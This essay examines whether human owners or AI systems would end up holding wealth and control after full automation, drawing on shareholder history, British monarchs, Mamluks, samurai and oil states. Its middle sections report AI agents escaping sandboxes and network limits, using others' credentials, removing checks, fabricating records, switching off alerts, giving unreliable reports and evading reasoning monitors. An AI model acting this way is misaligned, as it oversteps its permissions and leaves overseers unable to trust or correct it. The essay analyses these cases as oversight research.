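Trammell and Patel expect patient owners to end up with nearly everything. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to rise without limit unless wars, heavy taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. When factory owners buy more machines but the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine is worth less and each worker is worth more. Saving by the rich therefore lowers returns and raises wages, which limits how far inequality can grow. A review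 of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found strong evidence that, at least in the American economy, capital is a poor substitute for labour.

Full automation would remove this limit. Robots could operate the extra machines and build more robots, so more capital would no longer make human work more valuable. Nearly all income would go to owners rather than being paid as wages.

Ownership is already very unequal. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares and the poorest half own 1 per cent. If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for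 income would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising from there, because people will save different fractions of their income. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half its income. After 50 years the spending family is about 117 times as rich as it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to just over 1 per cent. It has almost no way to catch up, since nobody in the family can earn a large salary.

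Large investors would also have better investment opportunities. New firms often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, when mainly founders, early employees and large investors can own them. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote.

Founders and early employees matter to the dispute with Beren because they are the newcomers who have kept old fortunes from taking everything. Trammell and Patel think this "wealth churn" will end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". A rich family could then own the AI that founds the next great company, just as it might own a building. In their view, wealth would concentrate among those who start out richest, save the most, take enough risk to grow without going bust, and bind their heirs to do the same. To prevent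 this, they recommend a steep tax on capital, preferably worldwide.

The blogger L Rudolf L had already argued that AI would fix people's relative wealth in place. Scott Alexander summarises and criticises the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI takes over all work, including starting companies, nobody can rise through talent. If AI also gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so leakage is zero and every share stays the same. L Rudolf L's best case resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where anyone important owes their position to something they or their family did before AGI.

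Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt, including that AI might kill everyone. He seems to take taxation most seriously, since voters who tolerate rich people today might be less generous towards rich people who are immortal and don't work. Large families might also break up fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. He doubts that this would change much, because some rich people would keep their money together.

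He also shows how quickly new differences in wealth could appear. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, somebody who saved half of it would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment. People born later would start far behind both of them. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026), Alexander calls permanent rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and abundance for all, though he does not explain how he judged its size.

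*On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post, doubts the assumption behind this discussion, that property rights would survive such a change. Even if those rights do survive, Beren's disagreement with Trammell and Patel remains.

### Who would own what the newcomers earn

Richard Arkwright was a barber and wig-maker before he made a fortune from cotton mills. No landowner could buy his ingenuity outright, and English law let him keep his profits. Newcomers have generally needed both something of their own to contribute and the right to own what it earned. An AI acting as an entrepreneur could contribute as much as Arkwright did, but under present law the profits would go to whoever owned the business.

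Beren's prediction requires AI newcomers that can own things themselves, rather than ones owned by other people, as Trammell and Patel's does. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who has written about gradual disempowerment, sided with Beren in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects that AI systems will know more than humans about the new forms of capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero.

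As long as AI systems own nothing, whatever one group of humans fails to capture goes to other humans. Some would go to governments and to the founders of AI companies and their private investors, and customers could get a great deal through lower prices. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth due to railways went to people who bought and sold the goods carried, and little to the railways' owners. Such leakage can ruin a particular class of owners without reducing humanity's share. Any figure that Beren takes from the Industrial Revolution or today's economy describes leakage from some humans to others. AI systems currently cannot legally own anything, so the historical rate cannot simply be applied to leakage from humans to AI systems.

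Beren accepts part of this. His argument concerns independent AI agents that can support themselves. He sees little economic reason to build them, because an AI that does what its owner wants is worth more to the owner. He expects them to come about through mistakes, hostile people, or companies giving their systems a bit more freedom each year. He would prevent them from existing and use AI only for tasks with limited goals.

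In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks several of those premises are unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital. He argues that AI systems would find it hard to do business without property rights, but that if they had those rights they would end up owning everything, because the best returns would go to the AI systems that pursued them.

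Both halves of this dilemma are too strong. Employees routinely trade property they don't own. A purchasing manager, for example, can order £1 million worth of steel without owning any of it, and AI systems could likewise trade on behalf of companies. If AI systems could also own property, a human with an equally good AI adviser could earn the same returns and would fall behind only by spending.

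How much ground a human loses to an AI system depends on how rich the human is. Suppose investments return 30 per cent a year, and someone with $1 million spends $50,000 at the end of each year while an AI system with $1 million spends nothing. The human falls behind at first, but $50,000 soon becomes trivial beside the growing fortune. In the long run, the human's wealth levels off at about 83 per cent of the AI system's. A person who starts with less than about $167,000 and spends $50,000 a year eventually runs out. Property rights for AI would therefore be most dangerous to people with little capital, and to anyone whose adviser was disloyal or worse than the AI systems' own.

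AI systems could also come to control wealth that they do not legally own. Roman slaves could not own property, but masters often let them manage a fund called a *peculium*. Some ran businesses with it and used the profits to buy their freedom. Masters allowed this because slaves worked harder when they had something to gain. The owner of an AI system may not need to reward it in this way, but might still let it keep and reinvest its earnings because that is more profitable than checking every decision.

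A human could also hold assets in their own name and follow an AI system's instructions in return for a fee. The AI system might not need a human at all to hold a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, since anyone with the secret key can spend it, whether or not a court would call them its owner.

Foundations are perhaps the most respectable way for owners to lose their share, because they have no shareholders. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts to gain a growing share of income if they spend slowly, and Zvi finds it funny that they considered these but not AI systems. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. A foundation that earned 50 per cent a year and spent 5 per cent would still grow by more than 40 per cent a year. Its human trustees might leave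 the investing to an AI system, and after enough years of good results they might have little reason to overrule it.

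## Owners, managers and machines built to obey

Trustees who never overrule the AI system that invests their foundation's money still legally hold that money, but they no longer decide what happens to it. Behind this is what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to serve your interests. The principal has the money or authority, and the agent does the work. For example, a roofer knows whether a homeowner's rafters need replacing and earns more if they do. The homeowner can only find out by climbing up to look or by paying a second roofer.

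Beren Millidge thinks this problem would make humans lose control of AI-run companies well before they lost their share of the wealth. Shareholders and British monarchs both kept their titles while other people took over the decisions, so their history is some guide to how that happens and what people lose when it does.

### Shareholders and managers

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. In many of them, ownership was so scattered that no shareholder could direct the managers. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T, for example, owned less than 1 per cent of its shares. Berle and Means generally treated a company as controlled by its managers if no shareholder held at least about a fifth of the shares. They classed 44 per cent of the companies,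 which held 58 per cent of the assets, as controlled by managers.

Small shareholders have little reason to resist a company's managers. Suppose someone owns 0.01 per cent of a company, and a $50,000 investigation of its managers would raise the company's value by $10 million. The shareholders together would gain 200 times the cost, but the one who paid for it would gain only $1,000. So nobody pays, and the managers go on deciding most of what shareholders hear.

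Later researchers narrowed the claim. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in 1974 that Berle and Means had guessed about half of the companies they classed as controlled by managers. In 1999 the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer found that only about 36 per cent of the largest listed companies in 27 rich countries had no shareholder with at least a fifth of the votes. Families controlled another 30 per cent.

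Managers who escape their owners' control seem to become lazy more often than they become thieves. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied American states that had made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from being replaced by a buyer. Companies there paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones and became somewhat less productive. Owners can still overrule managers. In 2021 an investment fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares got three of its candidates onto the board against the managers' wishes, because much larger shareholders voted with it.

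Shareholders also did very well in the century when managers supposedly took over. American shares returned 6.7 per cent a year after inflation, so losing control cost shareholders much less than one might expect. But outside checks on managers helped them. The law makes managers publish accounts, auditors check them, courts punish fraud, and rivals want the managers' jobs. These checks work because outsiders can more or less understand what a manager has done.

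### How British monarchs lost the power to refuse

David Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he asked how kings went from owning everything and holding absolute power to being figureheads who get very little of the surplus. He fears that humans could likewise become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand.

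English kings never owned everything, but they once governed, and they lost that power slowly enough for us to trace how. They lost their financial independence first. In 1685 Parliament granted James II the customs and other taxes for life, which gave him enough money to rule without Parliament in peacetime. After a Dutch invasion drove him out in 1688, Parliament granted his successors the customs for only a few years at a time. Wars with France cost far more than the Crown's ordinary income, so monarchs had to keep asking Parliament for money, and it has met every year since 1689.

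In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual payment. Those lands still belong to the monarch in name, but the monarch can't sell them or keep the profits, which were about £1.1 billion in 2024–25. The government's grant to the monarchy that year was £86 million.

Ministers gained control of information more gradually. William III and Anne regularly presided over the cabinet, but George I stopped attending in about 1717. Ministers then began to settle matters among themselves and bring him their conclusions. Later monarchs still read many papers. In 1850 Queen Victoria complained in writing that her foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, was altering measures after she had approved them. The prime minister dismissed him the following year, but by 1855 Palmerston was prime minister himself.

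The monarch's power to refuse disappeared between 1784 and 1835, though no law abolished it. In 1783 George III dismissed a government that had a majority in the House of Commons and appointed William Pitt. Pitt won the election of 1784, partly because the Crown had jobs, pensions and seats to hand out. Parliament spent the next fifty years cutting back that patronage. In March 1829 George IV rejected his ministers' plan to let Catholics sit in Parliament, and they resigned. He asked them back the same evening because nobody else could form a government. William IV was the last monarch to try replacing a government that had a majority. The ministers he brought in in 1834 failed to win a majority of their own and were gone by April 1835.

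George IV had the legal right to refuse, but he had no other ministers who could get the Commons to grant money. His right to dismiss the ones he had therefore gave him very little power.

Parliament gained power mainly through an invasion, quarrels over religion, the cost of war and the growth of organised parties, rather than through new technology. Industrial towns helped to bring about the electoral reform of 1832, but George IV had given way before then. The royal case therefore gives no evidence about whether new machines take power from rulers. It is relevant to AI only if humans come to depend on AI systems as kings depended on ministers, for money and information, with no replacement available.

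### Companies run by AI

Millidge expects human owners to lose control of companies run by AI systems. Managers already know far more than investors about how their company works, and they care about that one company while an investor may own shares in hundreds. In his view, ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses. AI systems running a company would be smarter and faster than its owners, would coordinate better with one another, and would often work in new industries that humans barely understood. Humans might permanently lose control while they still legally owned everything.

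Speed alone can greatly reduce the share of a company's decisions that its directors examine. Suppose a board meets eight times a year and examines 50 decisions each time. If the company makes 1,000 decisions a day, the directors examine about one in 900. If AI makes the company a hundred times faster, they examine about one in 90,000.

Even a developer watching closely can be slow to react. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training offline got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system issued an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

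Owners could use other AI systems to check the ones that run the company, but this wouldn't help much if the checkers were copies of the systems they checked. Owners who distrusted every available system would be in George IV's position, since they could dismiss one system but would have to appoint another much like it.

In other ways, AI systems are easier to supervise than managers. Developers can record everything an AI system does, put a copy of it through a thousand staged temptations, and retrain it if it fails, none of which a board can do with its chief executive. Millidge's comparison with managers omits these advantages, which lead to the main objection to all the historical comparisons.

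### An agent built to serve

AI developers make the agent themselves, choosing what it learns from, scoring its behaviour, adjusting it until it scores well, and testing it before release. Chimpanzees had no such control over what humans became, nor nobles over industrialists. Kings picked their ministers and shareholders elect directors, but only from people who already have ambitions of their own.

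The groups in the historical cases lost power to parties pursuing their own interests, but an AI trained to pursue human interests might have no others. This is the strongest disanalogy in the debate, because it affects the cause of the loss and not just the circumstances. The nearest precedent is probably the dog. Dogs have never threatened human control, but they are a poor test because they never became cleverer than their breeders.

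A commenter on Millidge's LessWrong post considered how reliable alignment would change his argument. It would be as if aristocrats with X per cent of the capital in the Industrial Revolution had also had X per cent of the industrialists and X per cent of the workers fully devoted to enriching them. A landlord with a fast stream would not have had to guess what a mill there could earn, because a devoted mill owner would have told him and handed over the profit. The new fortunes would have gone to the old owners in proportion to what they already had, so aristocrats who started with 40 per cent of the capital would have kept that share.

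The commenter assumed that nobody used violence and that the solution to alignment was "competitive", meaning that loyal AI would perform about as well as AI that served nobody. Small differences in returns would then take a long time to matter. Suppose disloyal AI systems start with 1 per cent of all capital and earn 30 per cent a year, while loyal ones earn 29 per cent for their owners. If everyone reinvests everything, the disloyal systems need almost 600 years to hold half of all capital. If loyal AI earns only 25 per cent, they need about 117 years.

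Another commenter doubted Millidge's claim that there is little economic reason to build independent agents. The commenter argued that employers pay more for people who can pursue a long-term goal, and that such people may also be better at staying on task. Developers have so far done what this commenter expected. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to finish difficult jobs with little human involvement.

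### Whether the training works

The aristocrats' devoted industrialists are a fair picture of AI only if the AI's devotion is very reliable. If a company gives its AI a million tasks a day and the AI serves it faithfully in 99.99 per cent of them, there are still 100 failures a day. The company can probably cope with these if they are unrelated, as it does with human mistakes. But copies of one model share the same flaws, so an unusual situation could make them all fail together, as when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

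OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

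Part of the difficulty is that owners want a model to persist with a task but also to stop when someone wants it to, and these aims conflict. OpenAI had been trying to fix what it calls "model laziness", where a model gives up before a task is complete. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but it may also push through those that people put there to stop it.

The evidence on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many serious misalignment warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it simulated cybersecurity work, it completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps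 GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes took an action even after reasoning that it was out of bounds.

AISI ran those tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have detected that the scenarios weren't real. Even so, if an agent behaves better in everyday work but worse under temptation, a principal who watches only the everyday work will trust it more as the risk grows.

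Anthropic's recent figures are better. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the problems could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1 per cent. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

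A model that knows it is being tested does not necessarily behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. The researchers were surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they understated how often the models respected warnings.

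OpenAI also uses AI auditors to search for failures that ordinary tests miss. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records for lost data without telling the user. In real use, one agent switched off security alerts because its user had told it not to send Slack messages.

None of these models was trying to enrich itself at its owner's expense. They behaved more like an employee who breaks into a locked cupboard to finish a job on time than like one who embezzles. This is somewhat reassuring, because Millidge's prediction requires AI systems to keep what they earn. The false reports are more worrying, because owners who can't watch the work rely on the agent's reports.

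### Passing loyalty on

An owner with a loyal AI today also needs its successors to be loyal. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of being as loyal as the last, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that loyalty lasts through ten generations is about 60 per cent. If the chance for each generation is 99 per cent, the chance over ten generations is about 90 per cent.

In practice, developers do repair failures. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse and withheld it from the public. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed on 17 November 2026. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as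 models improve.

People need to see a fault before they can repair it. Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which gives them an advantage over any board of directors. This advantage may not last. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading checks on its reasoning.

AI systems are also doing more of the work of building their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published the same month, judged the model still well below the company's human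 researchers.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" in capability for AI self-improvement. OpenAI warns that a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. The damage might look like ordinary work and weaken the safety measures for later models. A disloyal AI might thus influence the character of its successor, which a disloyal minister could not do.

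Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", but in September it raised the rating to "low" because of the incidents that had come to light in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI likewise warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

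### Loyal to whom

Alignment usually means that an AI does what its developers or users intend, and most people are not the developers or users whose intentions matter. A company's managers direct its AI. Even if it does exactly what they intend, shareholders still have the problem Berle and Means described, and the managers have a much better tool for getting what they want.

Under the commenter's arrangement, each owner would have devoted AI in proportion to their capital. The poorest half of American households own 1 per cent of listed shares, so on that measure 1 per cent of the corporate AI would work for them. Most people could have hardly any wealth or power even if humanity kept all of it.

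Duvenaud argues that humans could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its user wanted. Each company would have to hand more decisions to AI because its rivals had, and each politician would come to rely on AI advice. He thinks the advice might make politicians better at representing voters in the short run. Loyal AI systems could also help their users notice the danger and negotiate a way out, which none of the historical groups could ask of their rivals. But competitors would still have to keep any agreement to slow down, and an AI's loyalty to one of them doesn't ensure that they all will.

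Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether the models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". Apollo will therefore judge the models by what their developers intend. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also objects to the developers' intentions, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

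## What happened to warrior classes once rulers stopped needing them

People who own little AI would have to rely on governments or richer people for support. How safe that is depends partly on whether anyone would still need them. Warrior classes once held land, income and office because rulers could not fight without them, and some of these classes still existed when cheaper soldiers began doing the same job.

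Suppose a province is worth 1,000 gold pieces a year to a king, and only a hundred trained horsemen can hold it for him. If they refuse to fight, he loses the province, so together they can demand almost 1,000 pieces a year in land, tax exemptions and offices. Then guns arrive, and 400 peasants with a little training can hold the province for 200 pieces a year. The horsemen still fight as well as before, but the king no longer has a reason to pay them more than 200, and he may start taking back what he gave them.

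This only works if the king can arm the peasants before the horsemen stop him, and if the horsemen have no other protection, such as another job he needs them to do.

### The Mamluks and the gun

The Mamluks were slave soldiers whom dealers bought north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus. They trained for years below the citadel of Cairo, especially in fighting on horseback. From 1250 they ruled Egypt and Syria, so the warrior class was also the government.

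Early guns were worse than bows in most ways. A professional archer could shoot six arrows a minute, while a gunner could fire at most once. Guns were also less accurate and could not be reloaded on horseback. But bullets pierced metal better than arrows did, and a gunner needed about a week of training, while an archer needed years. A state with guns could therefore expand its army quickly. The Ottomans doubled their Janissaries, an infantry corps that increasingly carried guns, from about 5,000 in the mid-fifteenth century to 10,000 in the early sixteenth. Plague and a weak economy meanwhile cut the number of elite Mamluk horsemen from around 12,000 in the fourteenth century to between 4,000 and 6,000 in the fifteenth.

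In the classic account, *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom*, Ayalon (1956) argued that firearms were the main reason the Ottomans defeated the Mamluks. The Mamluks, he thought, had neglected guns because they considered fighting on foot with one beneath a horseman.

Later historians, including Robert Irwin, have disputed the role of pride. Mamluk armies had used cannon in sieges since the fourteenth century, and they formed infantry units with guns around 1490, during a war in which they beat the Ottomans in several major battles. Horsemen elsewhere did not fight with guns either, because the guns of the time did not suit them. The Mamluks lacked metal, timber and saltpetre for gunpowder. Their sultan Qansuh al-Ghawri sent men to look for copper and saltpetre, and from 1507 he got wood and copper from the Ottomans. *Mounted Archery and Firearms* adds that Ayalon never examined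 whether Mamluk archery was technically inferior to Ottoman guns.

Pride and privilege did matter inside Cairo. In 1497 the young sultan al-Nasir Muhammad used a unit of black slaves with guns to defeat two powerful Mamluk commanders who had rebelled against him. These cheaper soldiers made him less dependent on the Mamluks. The following February, according to one chronicler, he let the unit's chief wear clothes reserved for the Mamluk elite and marry a Circassian slave. The Mamluks killed the chief and about 50 of his 500 men and lost two of their own, and the sultan promised to sell the rest of the unit. Rivals killed the sultan that October.

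The horsemen could stop their own ruler from replacing them, but they could not stop a foreign ruler from doing so. On 24 August 1516 they met the Ottomans at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria. Sultan Selim had about 10,000 foot soldiers, mostly Janissaries with guns, behind 300 carts that carried cannon and were chained together to block cavalry. The Mamluks had brought perhaps 25 or 30 cannon from Egypt. They lost the battle, and Qansuh al-Ghawri died. His successor gathered 100 carts of his own for a battle near Cairo in January 1517, but lost again, and the Ottomans hanged him in April.

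Guns were only part of the reason the Ottomans defeated the Mamluks. The Ottomans also had more men, and the Mamluk governor of Aleppo deserted with his troops during the first battle. The Ottomans later made him governor of Egypt.

The Mamluks had lost their state but kept some of their privileges. Egypt's new rulers kept many of them in service because they wanted people who could collect taxes and keep order. This second role kept the class rich for almost three centuries after its defeat, and by the eighteenth century Mamluk households dominated the province again. Another governor, Muhammad Ali, massacred their leaders in 1811.

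### The samurai and their bonds

A Japanese government inherited a warrior class, the samurai, and decided to do without it. The samurai and their families made up 5 or 6 per cent of Japan's roughly 30 million people. Under the shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1867, they had a monopoly on military and political power, and their lords paid most of them hereditary stipends in rice.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) offers the samurai as a precedent for what AI might do to people, since the world's best swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. This simplifies the history, because samurai privileges had already outlasted most of their military use by several generations. Samurai had used guns since the sixteenth century, and for some two hundred years before the 1850s they had almost no wars to fight. Many worked as officials and some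 had little to do, but they continued to receive stipends.

In 1868 samurai from a few south-western domains overthrew the shogun's government and set up another under the emperor. The new leaders wanted a national army that could stand up to Western powers, and they needed the money that went to samurai stipends to pay for it. Sakeda and Akita describe in *The Samurai Disestablished* how the leaders then dismantled their own class in stages. They told the lords to cut stipends in 1869, let samurai stop wearing swords in 1871, and allowed them to farm and trade in 1872. In 1873 they introduced conscription, which brought commoners into the army.

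By then some samurai had already lost most of their income. Abei Iwane came from a domain that had fought on the losing side in 1868. His father's hereditary stipend had been 65 koku of rice, and his own was 16. One koku is 180 litres, roughly what one person eats in a year.

*The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) reports that samurai stipends still took between a quarter and a third of all government spending in the 1870s. In December 1873 the government offered to replace stipends under 100 koku with a sum worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. About a third of eligible samurai accepted this offer or a wider one made in 1874. In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds. The voluntary and compulsory exchanges together came to 210 million yen, or nearly half of Japan's national income that year. The state's yearly payments fell to 12.8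 million yen, from 34.6 million before 1868.

The scale that Basco and Tang reproduce strongly favoured small stipends. Someone with a stipend of 20 yen a year received bonds worth 14 times that amount, paying 7 per cent interest, while someone with 80,000 yen a year received bonds worth five times the stipend, paying 5 per cent.

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Value of bonds (yen) | Yearly interest (yen) | Loss of income |
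|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 280 | 19.60 | 2% |
| 80 | 920 | 64.40 | 19.5% |
| 120 | 1,320 | 79.20 | 34% |
| 520 | 4,550 | 273 | 47.5% |
| 1,500 | 11,250 | 562.50 | 62.5% |
| 80,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 75% |

Small holders did worse than the last column suggests. At Tokyo prices in the early 1870s, 19.60 yen bought a little over three koku of rice, enough to feed a family of three, with nothing left for rent or clothes. The stipends had originally been paid in rice, but the bonds paid a fixed number of yen, and the price of rice roughly doubled in the four years after the exchange. The government did keep its word, and had repaid all the bonds by 1906.

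Samurai Archives, an online reference work, treats the loss of income and status as the main cause of the revolts that followed. The largest began in the south-western domain of Satsuma in 1877, under Saigo Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868. The government took about eight months to win. Conscripts did much of the fighting, but the government also recruited former samurai as police and sent them into battle. The rebels also had rifles and cannon, but they ran short of ammunition.

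Some former samurai did well afterwards. The law let them use their bonds as capital for new national banks, and the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. By 1879 samurai and nobles had supplied 76 per cent of the banks' capital. However, only 27 per cent of the bonds' value went into national banks, and by 1884 more than half of the banks' capital was in Tokyo, where many of the wealthiest samurai lived. In Ishikawa, where the value of bonds per head was about three times the national average, an inspector reported in 1882 that most former samurai did no work and increasingly faced hunger and cold.

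Schooling helped former samurai more reliably than bonds did, because few commoners under the shoguns had more than an elementary education. *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025) finds that samurai families remained overrepresented in Japan's elite, though less so over time. Sons of elite fathers, whatever their origin, were about 30 times as likely as other men to join the elite.

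Former samurai ran the government that abolished the samurai's stipends, which, along with the danger of revolt, probably helps to explain why it paid them so much compensation. Once the samurai had lost the income they received as a class, individuals prospered or failed according to what other work they could do. The Mamluks had also survived by doing other work. People replaced by AGI would find this much harder, because AGI could by definition do the office work, teaching and banking as well.

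Losing their old role also made it harder for samurai to justify being paid. In 1874 Abei, the man with 16 koku, wrote an angry letter to his governor, accusing officials of preventing him from giving up his stipend. He argued that anyone who took "an unearned income for even one day" deprived somebody else of a day's labour. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the former samurai in his area wanted to give up their stipends, but taxpayers who received no stipend had more reason to agree with him.

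### Why governments look after their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others, applies the same reasoning to everybody. So does *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, the blogger L Rudolf L. Put together, their argument about the state runs roughly like this:

1. Governments depend on their people for work, taxes and military service.
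2. Healthy, educated and reasonably free people provide more of all three, and can withhold them if their rulers treat them badly.
3. Rulers therefore have a selfish reason to provide schools, hospitals and political rights, and countries that fail to do so fall behind.
4. AGI could do the work and the fighting, and governments could live on taxes from AI companies.
5. Governments would then lose this reason to treat people well.

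The first step is easy to support, since income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of the American federal government's revenue, mostly from people's earnings. Some history supports the third. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote", and parliament approved the vote for nearly all men within a decade of introducing general conscription. Carvalho adds that industrial countries built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. He thinks that if AI ended the mutual dependence of rich and poor, elites would have reason to cut back public education and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

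Being useful has often failed to protect people, though. American cotton planters depended completely on enslaved workers but gave them no rights. The workers risked terrible punishment if they tried to leave or strike, so their usefulness gave them almost no bargaining power. The argument therefore depends on its second step, which doesn't hold in every society.

Slavery shows that people's lives can be very bad even when they are needed, contrary to Duvenaud's remark to Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He is more convincing when he says that Western states have treated their people well over the last two or three centuries partly because they needed them, since by the end of that period most of those people could strike, move and vote.

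He also expects people without jobs to become a nuisance to the state. Governments can tolerate protest today, he argues, because most people have to go to work and cannot block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do, and AI to help them organise, a government might restrict their freedom in order to survive. It would also no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. He also worries that people who all live on payments from a fixed fund would gain nothing from one another's success, and that each would have a reason to argue that other people's way of life deserved less.

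Existing pensions suggest that this second danger is avoidable. Pensioners also share a limited budget, but they seldom campaign against one another, because the same rules set everyone's pension. They usually campaign together for a larger budget.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are the main evidence for what happens when a government does not need its people's taxes. Oil brings in a lot of money and takes few workers to produce. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries, using data from 1971 to 1997, and found that those most dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences such as income.

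Equatorial Guinea is the kind of case that worries Drago and Laine. In the 2000s, oil made it one of Africa's richest countries per head, but most of its people stayed poor while the president, in power since 1979, and his family became extremely wealthy.

Critics of Ross's comparison point out that dictatorship and dependence on oil can have a common cause, because a badly governed country may develop few other industries. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Ross has replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil from foreign companies and started to receive most of the money.

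Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and has saved roughly $2 trillion in a state fund, which is more than $300,000 per person. It remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that Norway spends money from its fund on public services, whereas Alaska pays its residents a cash dividend.

Norway had been a democracy for generations before it found oil, so its case mainly shows that good institutions can survive sudden wealth. The state also still needs its people's work. Its oil fund pays for about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxes on an ordinary working economy. Norway's case therefore doesn't show whether its institutions would last if the state could manage without that work.

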